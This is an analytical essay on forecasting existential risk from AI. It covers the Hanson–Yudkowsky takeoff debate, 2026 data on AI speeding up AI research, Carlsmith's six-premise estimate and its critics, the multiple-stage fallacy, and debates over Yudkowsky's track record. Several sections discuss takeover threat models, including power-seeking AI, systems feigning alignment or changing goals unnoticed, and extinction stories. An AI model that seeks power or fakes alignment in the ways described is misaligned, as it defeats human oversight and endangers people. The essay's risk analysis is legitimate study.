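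Yudkowsky later called disputes over which past cases to compare AGI with "reference class tennis". In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he describes a critic who dismissed the intelligence explosion because it belonged with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly come true 0% of the time. Hanson also recommended the outside view, but he expected an enormous transformation.

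Yudkowsky accepted that past cases are the best guide to some questions, such as how long Christmas shopping will take. He thought they work well when there are a dozen of them and the new case resembles them as closely as they resemble each other. Hanson's list has only four cases, but it meets the second condition better than one might expect, because animal brains and steam engines are already so unlike each other that AGI hardly stands out.

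Yudkowsky recommended a "weak inside view" for something really new. This means picturing the causes at work and drawing rough conclusions only where the support strongly favors one side. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power that chip engineers had kept up for decades. He was confident that progress would speed up if minds that think a million times faster replaced the engineers, but he wouldn't say by how much. Someone who merely extended the old trend would be assuming that how fast the engineers thought made no difference.

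Yudkowsky also argued that no earlier trend could have revealed the importance of the first molecule that copied itself. This is a good example of the outside view failing, but it is much weaker evidence for the inside view, because he admitted that he wouldn't have foreseen birds and squirrels either.

Hanson replied that everyone understands new things through abstractions learned from old ones, and that no feature is deep for every purpose. To calculate the energy a hammer delivers, one needs its length and head weight, but to judge it as wall art, one needs its colour and texture. He classified AGI by growth because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts of growth economics on many different cases. Yudkowsky's ideas about "optimization" had no such record, and Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show that they worked.

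This is a clear case of discounting, and it is a reasonable rule for deciding how confident to be. An untested theory may be right, but its author has had few chances to discover that it is wrong. But the rule supports Hanson's own forecast less well than he suggests. Economists tested their theories mostly on human-run economies of the industrial era. Those tests are a reason to trust the theories on how innovations spread between firms, but they provide little evidence on whether four jumps over 600 million years form a pattern.

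Hanson was modest about whether the pattern of past growth would hold. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it broke, he put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. But if the chance of a sudden takeover is below 1%, a takeover happens in at most 2% to 4% of the futures in which the pattern breaks. The growth record can't justify so low a share, because in those futures it no longer predicts what happens. Hanson needed his other arguments, about leaking information and the thousands of small insights, to justify it.

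In his 2023 essay *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson still expected a jump to much faster growth within the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. He also still thought a takeover by one self-improving system would need an unlikely combination of events, such as an AI improving far faster than its rivals and changing its goals without its owners noticing.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

Eighteen years after the debate, there is evidence about the feedback itself. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' time for every day of human work. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Luke Emberson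 of the research group Epoch AI found that the value of this use had recently been doubling about once a month.

Success rates are more informative than measures of activity, because agents can be active without making progress. In its November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents finished delegated tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Part of the gain may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. The agents' abilities are also uneven. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing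 inference code, the software that runs finished models.

The best evidence on whether AI research as a whole has sped up comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, including results for unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's recent progress on well-defined tasks was about 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

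Even here, the answer depends on the choice of comparison. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

Many well-informed people had expected less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

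The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is still far too weak to produce runaway gains. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the series above, that would roughly mean a k between 0.1 and 0.2, so that feedback adds only 11% to 25% to each gain. The essay, published in September, also argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's findings are now evidence against that claim.

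Naam's November essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), makes a stronger case against forecasts based on benchmarks. One such method implied that the best AI in September could complete tasks that take humans 26.7 hours with 80% reliability. His estimate from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Some of that gap may come from researchers giving agents tasks that nobody could have done, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

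### How the predictions fared

Hanson was right about the general course of AI development. No small project hand-coded a mind that then rewrote itself. OpenAI describes research as a long series of steps, from designing an improvement to testing it at scale, in which a failure at any step can delay the rest. It names computing power as another limit. These steps resemble the thousands of small insights that Engelbart's team lacked. Several companies are also advancing together, and the acceleration has taken months and years, whereas in the foom scenario it could have taken days.

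Hanson did badly at predicting which kind of AI would come first. He guessed that it would be emulations, computer copies of individual human brains, and that these would take two to six decades. He went wrong by deferring to most older AI researchers, accepting "at face value" their view that success by other routes was many decades away. Neural networks trained on data now do much of the work at the leading AI companies, while nobody is close to emulating a human brain.

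Yudkowsky's qualitative prediction has held up well. AI has begun to do the work of the engineers who build it, and progress has sped up, as he expected. Extending the trend of 2024 and most of 2025 would have predicted too little progress. But he was wrong to expect a small start, and the pace has roughly doubled rather than staying flat or exploding, the only two outcomes he allowed for.

He could answer that AI does not yet improve itself without human help. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed discussed ideas behind its model GPT-6 Astra and credited them to humans. They also said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the human share of the ideas may already be shrinking. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

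Nobody has yet tested what happens when AI does all of the research, including choosing what to work on. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the pace of research then levels off, or rivals keep up by copying each other, Hanson's doubts about a takeover will look sound. Yudkowsky's scenario will look much more likely if one company's systems get far ahead of everyone else's. Hanson's prediction about growth also remains open, since the world economy still takes decades to double. The case for extinction also depends on what aims a superintelligence would have, and the speed of AI research is little evidence about that.

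## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and the penalty for detailed arguments

Faster AI research would end human control only if several other things also happened. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) listed six conditions for one kind of catastrophe, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. A calculation like this shows how many doubtful steps a prediction of doom can contain. Critics answer that the same method would make almost anything look unlikely.

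### Why detail should lower confidence

By the conjunction rule of probability, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Every possible future that contains both also contains each one, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

People break this rule easily. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, an outspoken and very bright woman who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Students ranked eight statements about her by probability. On average they put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and decision theory did the same. When people saw only those two statements, 85% chose the longer one, according to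 Charness, Karni and Levin (2010).

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by saying that people judge how well a description fits Linda and report that as its probability. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. Collins reports in *Debating the conjunction fallacy* that Tversky and Kahneman also gave some students a list with only the longer statement and others a list with only the shorter one. The longer one still got the better average rank, 3.3 against 4.4. This answers the objection that people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist".

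In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) applied the lesson to predictions. In a 1982 experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the USA and the USSR would then break off relations. Another group estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability. Yudkowsky thinks they should have cut their estimate by a factor of at least four. He advises taking each detail of a story separately and asking how anyone knows it. For example, if a futurist describes a nanotechnology arms race that begins when China breaks a treaty, Yudkowsky would ask how the futurist knows it will be China.

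A reader of the essay replied that a detailed story can be informative. Someone who had never thought of Poland might realise that an invasion was fairly likely and would end relations. That is a good reason to raise the estimate for a break in relations, but the estimate for an invasion and a break together must still be lower.

The conjunction rule is the best basis for discounting detailed arguments, but it doesn't show how much to discount them. Adding a step that is 99% certain barely lowers the probability of the whole argument, so a critic of a long argument has to say which steps are doubtful.

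### The six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. The report covers catastrophes before 2070 in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. His credence in each premise is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand the uses of power | 65% | 65% |
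| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

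Carlsmith based the 65% for premise 1 on forecasts of AI progress that he doesn't defend in the report. He thought companies would want systems that plan because planning helps with many tasks, though he left a 20% chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems would be used instead. Companies now sell AI agents that plan, so both premises look much more likely than they did in 2021. Even so, setting both to 100% raises the final figure only to 9.9%, because most of the doubt is in the later premises.

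He found premise 3 much harder to judge. A system can be safe without perfect goals if it behaves well in the situations it meets, and its developers can limit those. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary tests would reveal many faults. But a system might pretend to be aligned, or a company might knowingly take the risk because its competitors did.

Carlsmith thought serious harm likely if alignment turns out to be hard and the incentives are strong. He left a 35% chance of avoiding a trillion-dollar loss, because smaller accidents might serve as warnings, or companies and governments might take enough care. A loss that size would be about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still very far from the defeat of humanity. He gave premise 5 only 40%, mainly because he expected each failure to bring recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties, just as nuclear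 accidents led countries to use less nuclear power. He says he hadn't thought much about premise 6.

Carlsmith had already tried to be modest in choosing these figures. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions are generally wrong. He also knew that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried, so their agreement was weak evidence.

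Carlsmith considered his 5% estimate uncertain. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Low and high guesses for the premises gave overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022, thirteen months after he published the report, he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't include new figures for the separate premises.

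### What other people made of the same premises

Twelve people reviewed the report, and most gave their own probabilities for the premises. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, assigning premise 3 a 0.1% chance and premise 5 a 0.5% chance. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah filled in his own figures before looking at Carlsmith's. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, and later about 4%.

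The forecasting company Good Judgment then asked superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, about the premises. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. The superforecasters first worked alone, answering nearly the same survey as the other reviewers. They then worked as a team on a platform where they could question each other's views, and made their last changes in May 2023.

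| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' median probabilities for premises 1 to 3 multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure. Their medians for premises 4 to 6 multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his. So they expected dangerous AI to arrive and alignment to be hard, but they thought people would contain the damage.

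Carlsmith considers premise 6 largely a question of ethics, on which he sees little reason to defer to forecasters. But replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%. They disagree with him mostly about whether a disaster would grow until humans lost control.

Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters' estimate. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how well their skill carries over to questions about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress in a separate tournament, but that weakness matters most for premise 1, which they were already more confident about than he was. Carlsmith concedes that if higher figures from them would have made him more worried, lower ones must make him somewhat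 less worried. He had also already expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was, which is a fair reason to change his estimate only slightly.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The main complaint about estimates like Carlsmith's predates his report. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance of passing all six. By March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets implied 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the case as his main example of an error he had seen many times.

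Trump won the nomination, but one result can't show that 2% was unreasonable, and Yudkowsky allows that a low initial estimate might not have been crazy. He criticises the method for three reasons. People don't imagine how much they would have learned if the early stages had gone through. A candidate who gets past four stages is probably much stronger than he first looked. People also forget that the outcome may happen in other ways. And they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, especially if they have read a lot about overconfidence, so a motivated sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

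A small change in each step makes a large difference:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all six |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 90% | 53% |

Someone who lowers every step from 90% to a more modest-sounding 70% has cut the conclusion by more than three quarters.

The problem of imagining the early steps is subtler. Suppose humanity is either bad at handling AI or good at it, and the two are equally likely. If it is bad at it, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance. If it is good at it, each has a 10% chance. The chance of all six is then

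½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

A forecaster who looks at each step on its own will give it 50%, the average of 90% and 10%. Multiplying six of these gives 1.6%, which is 17 times too low. Multiplication works if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Once the first step has happened, humanity is nine times as likely to be bad at handling AI as good at it, so the probability of the second step is 82%. The third is 89%, and each of the rest is almost 90%. The product is then 27%. But to reach it, the forecaster has to raise her estimate for the second step from 50% to 82% just by imagining that the first has happened.

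Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the argument's format. Assigning a cautious 50% to each premise gives about 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three, and Carlsmith's total lies between these. Soares split the same argument into three premises, assigned them 85%, 95% and 95%, and got 77%. When he tried six premises without much thought, he got 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he, too, was failing to raise the probabilities of the later steps enough.

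Carlsmith tested his figures with a three-premise version, using 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that splitting the argument into six premises didn't distort his estimate, because he admits he was already used to the six premises.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some predictions do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and that lightning will then strike you while a shark is eating you, multiplying the probabilities is the right response. He thinks the skill lies in splitting an argument where its real uncertainties are and making any common cause a separate premise. He also said, in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that a single overall estimate can hide how many things it depends on.

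Yudkowsky's label also makes it too easy to dismiss a calculation without finding the mistake. He called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and several readers took his side because they couldn't see the alleged errors. One commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time.

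The reviews give some idea of how much the format affects the estimates. Soares's estimate fell by eight percentage points when he went from three premises to six. Daniel Kokotajlo, another pessimistic reviewer, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%, perhaps partly because he counted other routes to catastrophe. These gaps are large, but far too small to explain the difference between Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Soares thought that difference showed a real disagreement about AI. He expected powerful systems sooner, thought alignment would be harder, and didn't believe governments would react sensibly to warnings.

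### Is survival the narrow target?

A year later, Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin above 90% and reversed Carlsmith's structure by listing what must go right to avoid it. Some leading organisation needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, and governments must not get in its way. Researchers have to see every lethal problem in advance, their managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones, and the technology must not leak. He calls ruin disjunctive because any one of these failures could be enough for disaster.

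Soares recognizes that listing many requirements for survival could be called the same fallacy in reverse, and he grants that the requirements are correlated, since a society that can meet one can probably meet others. If fifteen requirements each had an independent 80% chance of being met, humanity would survive only 3.5% of the time. But Soares says that adding problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every requirement, the chance of survival is at least 10%. His confidence therefore depends much less on the number of obstacles than on his low opinion of institutions, for which his main evidence is the American government's response to Covid.

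A commenter, titotal, noticed that the list leaves out a doubtful assumption, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger defended the assumption by pointing to Go, where AI went from its first win against a professional to permanent superiority in about a year. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also makes this assumption disjunctive, since any one of several advantages over humans, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough.

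That is a legitimate way to strengthen one premise, but it does not strengthen the others. If it were certain that humans would lose once the damage passed a trillion dollars, Carlsmith's overall estimate would rise from 5% to 13%.

The same limit applies to whole routes to disaster. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Suppose instead that all five require the same premise, which has a 20% chance of being true, and that if it is true, each route independently has a 50% chance of leading to disaster. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the total is only 19%. Adding more routes that require this premise couldn't raise the total above 20%.

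### Five stories of extinction

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans according to who, if anyone, intends the killing. They tell one story for each category.

| Who intends to kill | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | Robots take over the economy and politics, machines replace farms, and people starve |
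| States | Automated drone armies answer each border violation with a bigger attack until war is global |
| Institutions | A robotics company in conflict with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine |
| Individuals | People who want humanity dead rehearse their attack in simulated worlds until it works |
| AI systems | A social media AI obtains a stolen AGI, and together they seize power and later use humans as raw material |

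The five categories cover every possible case, but only because someone either intends a killing or doesn't. The same categories would fit massacres by any means, however implausible, so the classification is no evidence of how likely any of these futures is. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. They offer the stories as an answer to people who ask how AI could cause extinction.

The five stories share some doubtful premises. All of them assume AI far more capable than today's, and most also assume enormous numbers of robots or drones. Anyone who doubts that AI will become that capable should assign a lower probability to all five.

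Not all of these stories depend on misaligned AI, however. Drones that follow orders perfectly could still fight the war, and an obedient assistant could help the terrorists. A reader who thinks alignment will be easy has good reason to doubt the last story but not those two, so these extra routes add to the danger. Carlsmith left out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so his 5% is not an estimate of all existential risk from AI. But a figure for these stories can't simply be added to his, because his total includes futures in which people live on without power, while Critch and Tsimerman consider only killing.

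### Details that carry weight

A useful test is to remove a detail and see whether the conclusion still follows. In these stories, companies start selling AGI by late 2026 and humanoid robots become commonplace from 2027. If both dates slipped by twenty years, the long-run danger would be no smaller. The dates only illustrate the general warning. They are probably wrong, but that is no reason to discount the warning, and their vividness should not make it more convincing.

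Illustrations can also be useful for planning. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one scenario may worsen another. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies makes terrorist attacks harder but also concentrates power. That conflict would be difficult to notice from a single probability of doom.

Other details are harder to remove. In his review, Soares described an AI that kills everyone at once with tiny machines it has spread through human bloodstreams. Carlsmith remarked that stories of a sudden takeover get harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking. Soares replied that there were other possibilities, including directly manipulating human minds and using physics nobody has discovered yet. If he is right, the tiny machines are also only an illustration. But if most versions of the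 takeover need one of a few technologies that may not work, the calculation should include that uncertainty.

The same test applies to predictions of safety. A common one is that AI will cause some limited accidents, the public will take them seriously, governments will agree on rules, researchers will find a solution in time, and every developer will adopt it. If each step has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole sequence has a 33% chance. Soares gave a similar example in which survival requires twenty years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Humanity would then have a 22.5% chance of survival.

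Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. For example, alignment could be so easy that even a careless research community manages it. He is right that this makes 22.5% too low, but the same reasoning applies to his own six premises, since a catastrophe could happen without all of them. Each product is the probability of one particular path, so the full estimate also depends on what happens in other futures. Carlsmith treats those futures as safe in his calculation, though he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in them, while Soares expects most of them to end in ruin.

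## Garfinkel and Sempere on track records and the selection of arguments

Reviewers of Carlsmith's six premises relied mostly on judgement and reached very different estimates, so an outsider has to decide whose judgement to trust. Two critics of the confident predictions asked where those predictions come from. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) looked at how Yudkowsky's earlier predictions had turned out. In January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere asked why people had put so much more work into arguments for the danger than into arguments against it.

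### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky wrote that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". The post contained few new arguments but alarmed many readers, and Garfinkel took this as a sign of how much they deferred to Yudkowsky. He thought they shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and often warns against it.

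The oldest of Garfinkel's six examples is about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guessed, in an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, that machines able to build things atom by atom would arrive by 2010. He was virtually certain that someone would misuse them, and expected human extinction by default. He saw only one defence, which was to build a superintelligence first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first tried to build AGI as quickly as possible.

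Two years later the institute expected its own small team to produce an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It also planned a new programming language, Flare, which it said would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

Garfinkel considers both predictions clear failures, but admits that his next three examples are more disputable. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky was confident that a few programmers with little computing power could suddenly overtake the world. By the early 2010s, he put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had large gaps. In 2016, he emphasized "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Critics such as Rohin Shah replied that the theorem implies little or nothing about real systems.

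Garfinkel's last example is that, as far as he could find, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account. Garfinkel concluded that the record was "at best fairly mixed" and that Yudkowsky tends to hold dramatic views too confidently. He put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent, which he still called extremely high.

### Is the list fair?

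Garfinkel warned that he had cherry-picked the examples. He later explained that he had formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record while reading old papers and mailing lists, and had chosen the cases that first came to mind. He conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his claim about deference, and said he might drop the example about coherence arguments.

A list like this can show that someone has made bad predictions, but not what fraction of their predictions failed. Five failures would be a poor record out of ten predictions, but might be an excellent one out of a hundred, depending on how hard the questions were.

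One commenter compared using the nanotechnology example to criticising someone for their high-school essays. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2002, and the forecast about his own team was hedged. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes the original wording, which described the forecast as "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Garfinkel replied that few twenty-year-olds devote their careers to the belief that a new technology will soon kill everyone, and that this belief closely resembles the one Yudkowsky holds now.

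Yudkowsky has since written that almost nobody attached probabilities to forecasts in 1999, and that being plainly wrong helped him notice his mistake. That is some evidence that he learned from it. The nanotechnology case is a good reason to doubt his sense of timing, as even one of his defenders in the discussion accepted, but a weaker reason to doubt his claims about what a misaligned superintelligence would do once it existed.

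The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection. He argued that people who do pioneering work get some things wrong, so a mixed record "is the price of entry". Cautious researchers may have cleaner records only because they never made a big claim. Yudkowsky worried about AI long before most people did, and many effective altruists later came to agree with him. Ngo thought that was better evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement than anything on the list.

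Garfinkel replied that originality and reliability are different things. The first person to take the Covid lab-leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and may have been early because they were overconfident. The agreement of later converts is also weak evidence, since Yudkowsky's own arguments persuaded many of them.

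Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but he would correct for that and then give real weight to Yudkowsky's overall view, because its main value is in showing which ideas to take seriously. He also pointed out that some people publish their own assessment, while others defer to their colleagues before publishing a figure. Checking track records will favour the second group, even if they contributed none of the ideas. The same difficulty led Lewis to ask people to keep two credences.

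Shah thought the exact probability mattered a great deal to people who decide how to spend money. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction is worth a ten-thousandth of what it would be without that danger, because humanity survives AI only one time in 10,000. At 50%, it is worth half as much. Other commenters guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, which would make it worth a twentieth as much.

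### A bad record doesn't make a claim false

Listeners should give a warning less weight the more often the speaker warns about things that turn out to be harmless. Suppose a new technology has a 5% chance of being deadly, and someone who would warn about 90% of deadly technologies says this one is deadly.

| Share of harmless technologies the person also warns about | Chance that this one is deadly |
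| --- | --- |
| 10% | 32% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 90% | 5% |

In the last row the warning is no evidence of danger, and the listener is back at 5%. She has no reason to go lower, because a person who warns about everything will also warn about the real dangers. So even if Garfinkel is completely right about Yudkowsky, a reader who had relied on Yudkowsky's word should go back to whatever the other evidence supports rather than conclude that AI is safe.

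The record matters even less for claims she can check herself, because if she can follow each step of the reasoning, it makes no difference who wrote it. Garfinkel had examined the reasoning separately, for example in an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. But few readers can check every premise, and on questions such as how hard alignment will be, most have to trust somebody.

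Some commenters feared that discussing people's credibility would crowd out discussion of their arguments. Garfinkel partly agreed. He thought it would be a bad sign if the most engaged people discussed track records more than about a fifth as much as arguments. But he thought someone with only ten hours to study the risks of nanotechnology might sensibly spend most of them working out whom to believe.

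### Sempere's unease

Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, wrote about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. His own estimate was around 10%. He had recently met someone who did badly on a calibration exercise but was 96% sure of doom by 2070.

One of Sempere's reasons was a distrust of long chains of reasoning built from imperfect concepts. He compared them to the case for taxing land, which seems airtight because nobody can make more land, so a tax on its value shouldn't discourage production. In practice, somebody has to measure what the land would be worth without the buildings on it, and that step can reintroduce inefficiency. Similarly, much of the early thinking about AI risk was about programs with an explicit goal written into them, and Sempere wasn't sure which of those worries apply to systems that developers train on data.

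He suggested asking how likely it is that the concepts in an argument are good enough to support it, and how high the risk would be if they aren't. Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance of doom, the concepts have a 60% chance of holding up, and the risk is 5% if they don't. The overall estimate is then

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%

Discounting the argument this way is better than ignoring it, because the critic has to say what happens if the argument fails. It also shows that the critic must distrust the concepts very strongly to bring 90% down to 10%. With the same 5% fallback, the critic could give the concepts only about a 6% chance of being sound.

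Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, answered that the change in technology had made him more worried, because trained systems are harder to understand than hand-written programs and give their developers fewer ways to control what goes on inside. If he is right, some of the old concepts may be wrong in ways that understate the danger.

Sempere also distrusted the social setting. He had noticed that people often became more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the pessimists live. At a rationality camp for young people, he was disturbed by how receptive they became to new ideas, true or false, once they were away from their normal lives. Bensinger thought the social pressure outside these circles was stronger and discouraged worry about AI. The idea of an AI takeover had sounded very strange to him, and he had needed time and people to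 discuss it with before he could weigh it properly. Both accounts could explain why people become more worried after they move, and those who move may have been more open to the idea in the first place.

### Twenty people against two

Sempere put most weight on how a community comes to have its arguments. One of his teammates compared AI risk to Christian apologetics, where far more people work full time on defending the faith than on refuting it. A fair-minded visitor would find an answer to every common objection and might conclude that believers had won the debate. People who think the case for AI risk is nonsense rarely spend years writing rebuttals, so the best case against it may never get written.

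Suppose twenty people look for arguments for a claim and two look for arguments against it. Each has a 60% chance of finding a plausible argument if their side is right, and a 30% chance if it is wrong.

| Average number of arguments found | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For, by twenty people | 12 | 6 |
| Against, by two people | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The list of arguments for the claim is much longer than the list against it whether the claim is true or false, so a reader should infer almost nothing from the difference in length. Six arguments for and one against would count against this claim, because twenty people should have found more arguments for it if it were true. But the reader could only conclude this if she knew how many people had looked and how often such searches succeed, and nobody has good figures for AI risk.

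She can judge the known arguments on their merits, but not those that nobody has found. Another eighteen people looking for arguments against the claim would have found about five if it is true and eleven if it is false.

Bensinger thought this mattered little for AI, because people had already argued about it for decades. Extra effort makes a big difference to whether anyone finds the tenth argument, but much less to whether anyone finds an important one after the first thousand. How much this helps depends on how hard the good objections are to find. If each person has a 50% chance of noticing an objection, there is a 75% chance that at least one of two people will notice it. If each person's chance is 5%, that falls to 10% for two people, and is 64% for twenty. So the obvious objections are probably already in print, but an objection that takes a specialist years to work out could easily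 be missing. Naam's calculations about AI research are an example of that sort of work by a sceptic.

Sempere remarked that nobody is paid by a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". Bensinger pointed out that he had published a long list of reasons for worrying less. He also warned Sempere that a critic could fault MIRI either way, by saying that it is filtering the evidence if it mostly gives arguments for doom, or that it isn't really so worried if it gives as many on the other side. Sempere replied that he didn't suspect anyone of hiding anything, since medieval theologians had produced plenty of proofs of God without a conspiracy. Experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still move him, but fuzzy arguments would move him much less. He had already admitted in the essay that he might have made it impossible for other people's arguments to change his mind.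 That is a serious drawback, because if the danger is real and new, fuzzy arguments may be all that anyone has until late.

Garfinkel has described a related effect that influences which risks people keep worrying about. Someone who first hears of a possible threat to humanity might reasonably give it a 10% chance of being real. If that figure is right, a thorough investigation would remove the worry nine times out of ten. Risks that nobody can investigate thoroughly stay at 10%, so a community ends up most worried about the risks that are hardest to analyse. The persistence of the worry isn't evidence of danger, but the worry isn't a mistake either, since nobody has learned anything that would justify a lower figure.

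### Deferring at a discount

An employee of the careers charity 80,000 Hours described a compromise in the comments on Sempere's essay. She takes the views of knowledgeable pessimists seriously and finds their arguments fairly persuasive, which leads her to a middling or high probability. She then lowers it to about 5% because of worries like Sempere's.

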